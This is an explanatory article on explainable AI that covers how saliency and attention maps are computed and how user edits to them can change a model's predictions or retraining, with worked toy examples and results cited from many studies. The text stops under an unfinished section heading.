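# Letting users edit explanation maps: how it works, where to start, and what it can change

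## What is an explanation map, and what happens when someone edits it?

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that shows which parts of an input mattered for a machine-learning model's answer. Over a photograph, it is usually a coloured layer, warm where a patch counted for a lot and cool where it counted for little. In a text, the map highlights words. The colours represent numbers, one per pixel, patch or word. Each number is an *attribution*, the importance score that a particular method assigns to that part of the input. Explanation maps are among the most popular tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why a model gave the answer it did.

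Most explanation maps are read-only, but some systems let the user edit them, for example by erasing or adding a patch. An edit can change the model's answer in some of these systems. Whether it does, and for how many inputs, depends on how the system uses the edited map.

A toy model makes this easier to follow. Suppose a bird classifier reduces each photograph to three numbers: how strongly it detects a cardinal's beak, a cardinal's body, and the sort of background that cardinals had in its training photographs. It then computes

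score = 2 × beak + 1 × body + 3 × background

and answers "cardinal" if the score is above 4. In one photograph all three features equal 1, so the score is 6 and the answer is "cardinal". The attributions are easy to read off: 2 for the beak, 1 for the body, 3 for the background. Half the score comes from what is behind the bird. That makes the background a likely *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

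### Where the scores come from

A method has to estimate the attributions for a deep network, because the network does not simply add up three named features. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists the main families of methods for text: perturbation, gradients, simple surrogate models, Shapley values (a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory) and attention weights. To edit maps, one only needs to understand gradients, a refinement of them called Grad-CAM, and removing parts of the input, though attention needs separate treatment.

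The gradient method starts from the toy case. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a score that is a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network's score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ and image $I$ is far from a weighted sum. But close to one given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives

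$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, computes the derivatives of the score with respect to all the pixel values at once. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues plotted the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot.

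This measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. In the toy model, the derivative for the background is 3 even for a photograph whose background feature is 0 and adds nothing to the score. Pixel gradients also tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

Grad-CAM works with larger units. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a grid, called a feature map, of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are things like parts of objects and the grid still keeps track of where they are. The method has two steps:

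$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average slope of the score with respect to feature map $k$, or roughly how much the score would rise if that pattern grew stronger. The map $L^c$ adds up the feature maps using those weights. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, because a negative cell probably belongs to another class. Selvaraju and colleagues report that without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object.

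The resulting map is coarse. In the networks tested, it was a 14 × 14 grid, which software then stretches over the photograph. The map separates the cat from the dog in a picture that contains both, which the pixel-level gradient pictures tested alongside it did badly. It does not show that the stripes led the network to label the cat a "tiger cat".

The most direct way to make an explanation map is to remove part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. In occlusion, the simplest version, a blank window slides over the image. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines a pixel's attribution as the average change in the output over the windows that include it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, all simulate removal and differ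 in three choices. The first is how to remove a part. A network expects a full image, so the gap has to be filled with something, such as grey, blur or values drawn from other data. The second is which model behaviour to measure, such as the prediction or the size of the error. The third is how to turn the results into one score per part, for instance by removing each part alone or by averaging over many combinations. Because of these choices, two removal maps of the same answer can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

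Occlusion can miss regions that matter, which affects the choice of where a user should start. If a model answers "cardinal" when it finds either a red crest or a red wing, blanking out one leaves the other to support the answer, so both get a score of zero. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes the problem as one of necessity: occlusion tests whether a cell is necessary given the rest of the picture, so it can miss cells that matter but are redundant. Its own method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the queried thing is in it. This tests whether a part is sufficient, and it needs 16 runs of the model for an 8 × 8 map, compared with 65 for occlusion.

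### Attention maps

Many networks, including the transformers behind current language and vision-language models, contain a step that blends information from all parts of the input, using weights that set how much each part contributes. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) writes the blend as $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of word $t$ and the attention weights $\alpha_t$ sum to one. A plot of these weights over the words, or over the patches of an image, is an attention map, and it looks just like an explanation map.

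An attribution measures how a part of the input affected the answer after the model has produced it, whereas an attention weight is used in computing the answer. A word can have a large attention weight and still make little difference to the output of later layers.

Jain and Wallace tested how much this matters. In one example, the model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, meaning firmly negative, and its trained attention fell heavily on the word "waste". They then constructed different attention weights that emphasized other words, including "was", and the score was still 0.01. Across film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient attributions, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged about 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that ignores word order.

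Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their constructed weights as evidence. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set separately for each text. With dozens of weights and a single number as output, such a search will nearly always find an alternative, but that does not show that a trained model would ever produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found tasks on which attention hardly mattered. On one news-sorting task, fixing all the weights at the same value lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so nobody should expect the weights to explain anything there. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention does predict the importance of input parts, but noisily.

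Those experiments used small text models. Results from 2026 on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are just as mixed:

- Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three model families with 3 to 7 billion parameters. How concentrated the attention map was had essentially no correlation with whether the answer was right (0.001). Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention cost 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the models did need those patches.
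- *AnswerMap* greyed out the top-scoring eighth of each image and counted how many correct answers changed, on questions about text in photographs. The figure was 18.8% for the best attention layer, 48.8% for occlusion, 53.4% for its own maps and 8.2% for random regions.
- *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model with a dedicated component for finding the relevant image regions. Masking what that component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

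It seems that an attention map can explain one model well and another poorly, so someone has to check each time. There is also more than one possible map, because a transformer has many layers, each with its own attention weights. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes the usual ways of averaging or multiplying these weights into a single map.

For editing, though, attention has an advantage that attributions lack. Because the weights are part of the computation, changing them can change the answer.

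### Faithful and plausible

The dispute over attention is about whether a map is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model's answer really depends on. A map is *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two, and that this confusion is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation. If that explanation is unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks odd.

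In the bird example, the faithful map looks odd because it puts the most colour on the background. A birdwatcher would prefer a map with all its colour on the beak and body, but that map would misdescribe the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a map. If they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the map. They can, however, judge plausibility, which researchers often measure by how closely a map resembles highlights that people drew, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as deleting the marked region and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. Sun adds a separate quality,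 utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do.

When a user redraws a map to match what they think should matter, the map becomes more plausible almost by definition, but it stays faithful only if the model changes with it.

### Three kinds of edit

Interest in editing maps grew out of complaints about static ones. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, sort the complaints in earlier research into three groups: maps show too much at once, users struggle to connect coloured pixels to objects and attributes, and users cannot probe further. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate the second problem with a map that highlights a red sports car. The user cannot tell from the map whether the answer depended on the object being a car, a sports car,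 or red, and has no way to ask. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, call such explanations one-way communication, and complain that even systems that let users modify an explanation often don't carry the change through to the model's reasoning.

That last complaint separates the kinds of edit. Suppose the birdwatcher wants the background out of the cardinal map. The same stroke of an eraser could do any of the following:

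| Edit | What changes | Score for this photograph | Answer | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | Cardinal | Unaffected |
| Display edit | The picture of the map | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | Cardinal | Unaffected |
| Prediction-time edit | The input: background masked to 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | Not cardinal | Unaffected |
| Training edit | The model: background weight cut from 3 to 0.5 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | Not cardinal | All scores use the new weight |

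A *display edit* changes how the map looks but not the model or its input. Such edits can be useful. For example, Panigrahi and colleagues built mock-ups with a slider that hides the less important parts of a map. This reduces clutter without misleading users, because they know the slider is a filter. But erasing the background by hand and then treating the result as the explanation is misleading. The edited map shows attributions of 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3 and would not reach the threshold, but the model still scores the photograph at 6 and still relies on the background.

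A *prediction-time edit* changes what the model uses for a single input. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built a bird classifier that allows such edits. It divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and compares the patches with those of similar training photographs. The user selects which patches to compare, and the system computes a new answer. In their example, using only patches from the body gave "Summer Tanager", and adding the beak gave the correct answer, "Cardinal". In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) let users redraw the attention map of a network that answers questions about images. The system multiplied the new map into the network's grid of image features, and the network answered the question again. Neither system changes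 the model's weights, so an edit does not affect the next photograph.

A *training edit* uses the corrected map to retrain the model. In the standard example, which Teso and colleagues use, a model mistakes a husky for a wolf because the wolves in its training photographs tended to stand in snow. The user marks the snow as irrelevant. One system then trains the model on copies of the photograph with the marked pixels scrambled and the correct label attached. Others add a penalty to the training objective. Either way, the correction is meant to carry over to photographs the user has never seen. Unlike in the toy version, retraining a real model shifts many weights at once and may not bring the intended one down to any particular value.

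We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the new answer is better. If the bird in the photograph is some other red species, masking the background fixed a mistake. If it is a cardinal, masking the background and retraining each turned a right answer into a wrong one, even though the retrained model relies less on a shortcut. With the background reduced to 0.5, a clear view of a cardinal's beak and body scores 3.5, which is below a threshold that suited the old weights.

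The sports car problem also applies to users' edits. If someone erases a patch of leaves, the edit marks only a location, and the system has to infer whether the user objected to the leaves, their colour, or everything other than the bird.

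## How does an edit change a prediction on the spot?

A network computes its answer in stages. A prediction-time edit takes effect at one of them, and only the later stages run again. The edit can therefore affect only those later stages, and in some systems it changes less than it appears to on screen.

### Choosing which patches to compare

The bird classifier that Nguyen and colleagues opened to users' edits has the name CHM-Corr++. It is an interactive version of CHM-Corr, which Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, designed to classify a photograph by comparing it with training photographs. The original system works as follows:

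1. A convolutional network turns the whole photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. The system shortlists the 50 training photographs with the most similar lists.
2. It divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and finds, for each of the 49 patches, the corresponding patch in each shortlisted photograph. A wing should be paired with a wing.
3. It uses an automatic heatmap to decide which patches are important.
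4. It computes the cosine similarity between each important patch and its partner, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The five highest similarities add up to the score of that training photograph.
5. It re-ranks the 50 photographs by score. The most common species among the top 20 is the answer.

In CHM-Corr++ the user takes over step 3 by clicking on patches, and the comparison and the vote run again.

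Adding the beak can change the prediction from "Summer Tanager", another red bird, to "Cardinal". Suppose, using invented numbers, that four body patches each match a typical tanager photograph at 0.80 and a typical cardinal photograph at 0.78. The tanager leads 3.20 to 3.12. The user then adds the beak, which matches the tanager at 0.50 and the cardinal at 0.90. The cardinal now leads 4.02 to 3.70, so cardinals fill more of the top 20 and the prediction changes.

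The network sees the intact photograph, with nothing blacked out, and the system leaves some patches out of the comparison. The drawback is that the system picks its shortlist of 50 candidates from the whole photograph, background included, before the user edits anything. If the right species is not on the shortlist, no selection of patches can produce it. Nguyen and colleagues show a Chipping Sparrow that the system first labelled a Baird's Sparrow. As the user tried other patches, the label changed to Clay-colored, Vesper and Savannah Sparrow, but never to the right one. Edits can also make a correct answer wrong, as when the label for a Rufous Hummingbird changed to Anna's Hummingbird.

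Patches a person would choose may not be better for the classifier, either. In the 2022 work, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen replaced the automatically chosen patches with up to five body parts that bird guides use: beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail. Accuracy on the test photographs was 81.54%, against 83.27% with the automatic patches. The five parts were the same for every bird, so a user who looks at each photograph might still do better. But the result suggests that the classifier gets useful information from patches a birdwatcher would skip.

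### Scaling the image features

Alipour and colleagues called their version "active attention". Their network takes a photograph and a question of at most 15 words, such as "What are the girls skating inside of?", and picks one of 3,000 possible answers. An image encoder turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid with 2,048 features in each cell. Normally the network computes its own attention map from the image and the question. In active attention the user's drawing scales the grid instead:

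$$F'_{ijk} = m_{ij}\,F_{ijk}$$

Here $F_{ijk}$ is feature $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $m_{ij}$ is the value the user drew there. That value scales all 2,048 features in the cell together, so 0 erases the cell and 0.5 halves it. The user cannot keep a cell's shape information while dropping its colour, and cannot change how the network processes the question. If the network misinterprets "inside of", no drawing can correct that directly. Alipour and colleagues suggest this limit is one reason active attention did not help people predict the network's mistakes better than a static map did.

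There is a less visible problem with editing a grid this late in the network. Each layer mixes information from neighbouring positions, so by the end, the cells over a bird may carry traces of what was behind it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far this goes. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of composite pictures in which the type of bird usually goes with a land or water background. They ran a classifier on each picture twice, once as it was and once with the background cue removed. At a chosen layer $l$ they overwrote the background cells of the first run with those of the second, and let the network finish. Their measure of success was

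$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

where $z(x)$ is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, $z(x')$ its score for the picture without the cue, and $z_l$ its score after the swap at layer $l$. A value of 1 means that the swap removed the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it removed none.

Swapping the cells worked early in the network but stopped working later. For 86 to 93% of the image and cue pairs, $W_l$ dropped below a low threshold and stayed there for several layers. The median drop came 57 to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. Wang and Lu tested two ordinary classifiers, one convolutional and one transformer, and did not test either of the editable systems above. But active attention and CHM-Corr both use features from the end of their encoders. If those encoders behave similarly, a user who erases the background's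 cells there would leave much of the background's influence in place.

Wang and Lu propose editing earlier. A small added network picks the layer to edit for each picture, and another fills the masked cells with an estimate of what they would contain without the cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as land birds over water, rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. Removing the cue from the picture itself reached only 85.7% and cut accuracy on pictures with the usual background from 98.1% to 93.0%. In use, the method needs only the picture and a mask of the unwanted cue. A user could draw that mask, but the experiments used masks from the datasets.

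### Raising or lowering a named concept

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) presents a model, SALF-CBM, that lets users specify what they object to in a region, which they can't do by clicking on patches or drawing a map. SALF-CBM is a concept bottleneck model, so it first scores an image for named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone.

To build it, they prompted a GPT language model for visual concepts that go with each class, which gave 4,741 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. To find where each concept appears without paying people to label it, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They drew a red circle around each position in a 7 × 7 grid in turn, which focuses CLIP on that spot, and recorded how well each concept fitted. They then trained a single layer to produce the same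 scores from the features of an existing classifier, which gives one small map per concept. The model pools each map into a single number $c^*_m$ and computes the score of class $l$ as a weighted sum, $z_l = \sum_m W_{ml}\,c^*_m + b_l$.

The user picks a concept $m$ and a region, and the system applies

$$c_m \leftarrow c_m + \beta I$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's map, $I$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\beta$ is a positive or negative correction. Only the final sum has to run again.

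In the one correction that Benou and Riklin Raviv describe, the model mistook a picture of traffic lights for a parking meter. When they inspected the region around the lights, they saw that the model had mostly found concepts related to signs. They raised "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region with $\beta = 1$, and the prediction changed to "traffic light".

If pooling takes a plain average over the 49 cells, raising a concept by $\beta$ in $n$ cells changes the class score by $W_{ml}\,\beta n/49$, apart from any rescaling. The change depends on the number of cells but not their position, so raising "a flashing light" in the same number of cells over the pavement would have produced the same new answer. Because the change is also proportional to $\beta$, a user who already knows the right class can make the model predict it by choosing concepts with positive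 weights for that class and raising them far enough. The corrected prediction therefore doesn't show that the model can now recognise traffic lights, though it does help with diagnosis by locating the fault in the step from pixels to concepts.

This concept bottleneck reached 75.32% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.35% for the original network with an equally sparse final layer, even though concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy.

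### Changing the input instead

In another group of tools, the user changes the input rather than the inside of the model. The model then processes the new input from the beginning, so no early stage retains information from the old version.

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that lets users edit a photograph of a face while watching a classifier's score. The tool uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic photographs from adjustable codes. It finds codes that reproduce the photograph, and the user blends in codes from other faces to alter the hair, skin tone or expression. One of the classifiers in the paper detects smiles, scoring faces from −1 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". Heatmaps from several methods highlighted mainly the mouth, as expected. But closing an open mouth barely lowered the score in some photographs.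 Darker skin and hair turned an uncertain case into a confident "not smiling", and more makeup pushed the score towards "smiling".

A heatmap could hardly have revealed the effect of skin tone, because it marks locations in an image and skin tone isn't confined to one location. Kirchler and colleagues caution that skin tone and lighting are hard to separate in edited photographs. Their evidence comes from a handful of faces and doesn't measure how often the effect occurs. The mouth also mattered, since adding a slight smile to one photograph flipped the prediction.

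*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for language models that redraws the map after each change to the prompt. The user selects a sentence of the model's output, and the tool computes gradient attributions for all the text before it and adds them up by word, sentence or paragraph. In the paper's example, a developer uses a model to recommend dishes, and its output calls a quiche "worth trying" for someone who can't eat eggs. The map highlights a sentence in a worked example in the prompt, about onion soup for a person who dislikes onions. The next line of that example wrongly recommends the soup, so the developer corrects it and runs the model again. When the developer later adds an explicit instruction about dietary restrictions, the output is "Not suitable for you", with strong attributions on that instruction.

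Here the user looks to the map for clues about what needs changing but never edits it. The new answer needs checking separately from the new map. In a second example, the model had set up an arithmetic problem with the right numbers but computed the wrong result. The developer removed some distracting annotations from the prompt, and the map became more focused on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

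### Highlighting text for a language model

Since 2024, researchers have also developed methods that make a language model attend more to a passage the user marks. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, call this prompt highlighting. An earlier method, PASTA, multiplies the attention weights of the marked words by a constant, then rescales all the weights so that they still sum to one. If the marked words have 0.2 of the attention and the constant is 4, their share becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) instead sets a target share and increases the attention on the marked words only when they fall short of it. The paper tested this on instructions that models tend to overlook.

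Both ways of editing need access to the attention weights, which fast implementations of transformers avoid storing. The method of Li and colleagues, SEKA, edits an earlier quantity. A transformer computes attention by comparing a query vector for the current word with a key vector $k$ for each earlier word. SEKA replaces the key of each marked word with, in simplified form,

$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

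where $P$ picks out the directions in which keys tend to move when a passage becomes relevant to the question, and $g$ sets the strength. Li and colleagues estimated those directions beforehand from artificial prompts. SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt in their timing test, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

They tested the methods on prompts that state an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it, with the new fact highlighted, and on biographies from which the model had to name a person's occupation. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

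| Highlighting | Score for following the new fact | Occupations correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 79.8% |
| Asterisks around the text | 57.7 | 82.9% |
| PASTA | 97.2 | 89.6% |
| SEKA | 99.0 | 91.0% |

On a third task, rewriting pronouns, plain asterisks did about as well as SEKA (95.8 against 95.2). When the answer lay somewhere in 30 passages, highlighting the middle ones helped the model find answers there, which it otherwise tended to miss. Highlighting all 30 could make it slightly worse at finding answers in the middle. In all these tests the researchers placed the highlights, usually on text they knew to be relevant. *Spotlight Your Instructions* leaves the effect of highlighting unimportant or deliberately misleading text to future work.

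### Pointing a vision-language model at a region

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and they do different jobs. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to the part of an image the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by how much attention it put on the panel they were asking about. They then chose a panel and redirected onto it all the attention that the 100 highest-scoring heads gave to the image.

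When asked for the strip's main event, the model now described the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, as judged by another language model. Guessing would give 16.7%. The same intervention on heads without this tracking behaviour gave 14.6%. On all 1,152 heads it gave 0.9%, because the output turned into nonsense. Gandikota and Bau also tested ordinary photographs by pointing the heads at an object and asking what was in that region. The model named the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% with the control heads. The rate fell to 61.7% for small objects.

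Such a tool would not work on every model. The best result was above 60% for all the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models tested, but 35 to 39% for two LLaVA models and 8.3% for Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suspect the heads develop only if the image encoder is trained together with the language model, but they have not tested this in a controlled comparison.

Their percentages measure how often the model follows the edit, which is what a user wants from a pointing tool. They don't measure whether the answer is right or whether the user pointed at the right thing. The model's wording may also not reveal that an edit was made. When Gandikota and Bau moved the target from panel to panel during a description, the model described the panels in that order but still numbered its paragraphs 1, 2, 3.

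### What the new answer shows

An edit shows a user how the model behaves under that edit, as the comic strips illustrate. Without steering, the model summarised the whole strip. With its gaze heads fixed on panel 4, it described panel 4. The edit made the second answer depend on panel 4, so it would be a mistake to infer that the first answer did too.

An unchanged answer is similarly limited as evidence. The classifier that answers "cardinal" for either a red crest or a red wing gives the same answer when the user keeps only the crest. The user learns that the crest is enough, but not whether the model used it the first time.

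If removing part of an input changes the answer, that is good evidence that the original answer depended on that part only if the edit did nothing else. Blacking out part of a photograph also adds a black shape, and the model may respond to that. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern, and it was wrong whether they had removed the most important patches, the least important or a random set. Across many photographs, once a quarter of the image was missing, the network's new answers were mostly unrelated to what was left.

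Masking irrelevant parts of an image can change a classifier's prediction, a problem called missingness bias. It is more worrying when the wrong answer looks reasonable. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant areas changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. A doctor trying out edits could easily conclude that the masked tissue was the reason for the diagnosis.

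There are several ways to reduce the problem, and each affects what an edit can tell the user:

- Fill the gap with something more realistic than black. This makes the input more familiar, but the filling is new content and the model may react to it.
- Drop the patch altogether. Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so the system can leave some out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way usually kept its answer, or moved to a related one, even with large parts missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which transformers are right and ResNet-50 is wrong. Using a transformer is not enough by itself, because the classifier in the brain scan example was one too, and its masked patches were black pixels.
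- Train the model on inputs with missing parts. Jain and colleagues did this with half of the patches removed at random, and ResNet-50 became much more stable. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports a similar benefit for text models, which also find inputs with removed words unfamiliar. The edits then describe the retrained model, which may rely on different things from the original.
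- Correct the output. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and learn a linear adjustment of its class scores, $R(z) = Wz + b$, so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the complete ones. This is cheap and needs only the model's outputs.

The last method's training target is always the answer to the complete input, even when the mask covers the tumor. A simple adjustment of the scores can't restore the missing evidence, but it can bias the model towards its original answer when the answer should change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from edits.

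Edits inside a network probably have the same weakness. In active attention, a user can pass the later layers a grid that is mostly zeros, which may be unlike anything they received in training. When Gandikota and Bau redirected all the heads at once, the model produced nonsense, an extreme case of what can happen when an edit pushes a model into a state it never normally reaches.

One easy check is to make an edit of the same size somewhere irrelevant. Jain and colleagues ran a version of this check on ResNet-50. They blacked out the regions that the network's own explanation map ranked highest, then did the same with maps from other models and with a random map. The prediction changed at about the same rate each time. If blacking out a random piece of sky changes the prediction "cardinal" as readily as blacking out the leaves behind the bird, the user has learned very little about how the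 leaves affected the prediction.

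## How is a user's correction trained into a model?

In the toy bird classifier, the training edit cut the weight of the background from 3 to 0.5. A few real systems let users change weights directly like this. Teso and colleagues describe one called EluciDebug, which sorts emails with a simple classifier that has a separate weight for each word. It shows the user which words led it to file a message under "work" or "personal", and the user can raise or lower the weights of those words.

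A deep network has no single weight for leaves or snow, so the system has to build the correction into training, either as a penalty in the objective or as new examples in the data.

### Adding a penalty

Training adjusts a model's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how wrong the answers are. To train on corrected maps, the system adds a second term, the *explanation loss*:

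$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and $L_{\text{exp}}$ grows as the model's map differs more from the one a person drew. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts, so the drawings have no effect when $\lambda$ is 0.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradients as the map. Their full objective is

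$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

with

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \qquad\qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

- $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the parts of an input, such as pixels.
- $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
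- $A_{nd}$ is the user's correction. It is 1 if part $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise.
- $g_{nd}$ is the gradient: the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to part $d$ of example $n$. It measures how sensitive the model's output is to that part.
- $\theta_i$ are the model's weights. The last term is a standard one that keeps them small.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

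Where $A_{nd}$ is 0, the bracket is also 0, so the penalty applies only to the parts the user marked. An example with no marks adds nothing to the middle term, so people need to correct only some of the training data.

The formula penalises large gradients in irrelevant places but does not reward them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. In many models, it should be small far from the decision boundary, where the answer changes. They also chose to penalise gradients at the marked pixels rather than delete those pixels, because a person's marks may be imprecise.

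The toy classifier shows how the terms trade off. Suppose it converts its score minus 4 into a probability $p$ of "cardinal" with the logistic function, the usual choice for two classes. The bracket for the background then works out to $(1-2p)$ times the background's weight. For the photograph in which beak, body and background all equal 1, and ignoring the last term of the formula, the losses are:

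| Weights (beak, body, background) | Probability of "cardinal" | Prediction loss | Penalty before weighting | Total, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 5.22 | 0.65 | 5.35 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the original weights have a lower total than the weights with the background cut to 0.5, so the correction is too weak to force that change. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the order reverses. The last row has the lowest total at both settings, and it gives what the user presumably wanted, the same confident answer without the background. The user never asked for larger weights on the beak and body, but the prediction loss produces them as long as those features are enough to tell cardinals from other birds.

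$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on a validation set (data set aside from training for this purpose). If the validation photographs contain the same shortcut as the training photographs, a model that uses the shortcut will get the best accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, a value off by a factor of ten did little harm, but one that was far too high made the prediction loss negligible, and the model did no better than guessing.

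Their clearest demonstration used images of handwritten digits, with a small grey square in a random corner of each. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when trained on digits without squares. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy returned to the normal level. Ross and colleagues had placed the squares themselves, so no one had to find or mark them.

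Ross and colleagues also looked at how many corrections a model needs. They made tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without corrections, networks always learned the corner rule. To make a network learn the top-row rule instead, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in around 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Marking 50 images was enough when every small batch used in a training step included some of them.

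A small gradient doesn't prove that the model ignores a region, because gradients can also be near zero far from the decision boundary. Penalizing all gradients, with every $A_{nd}$ equal to 1, can by itself improve a model's performance on new data, so a gain in accuracy may not come from the user's choice of region.

If nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, marking the inputs it is most sensitive to, training a second model with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs, and repeating the process. An expert then chooses among models that are all accurate but rely on different inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already recovered normal accuracy.

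### Turning the correction into examples

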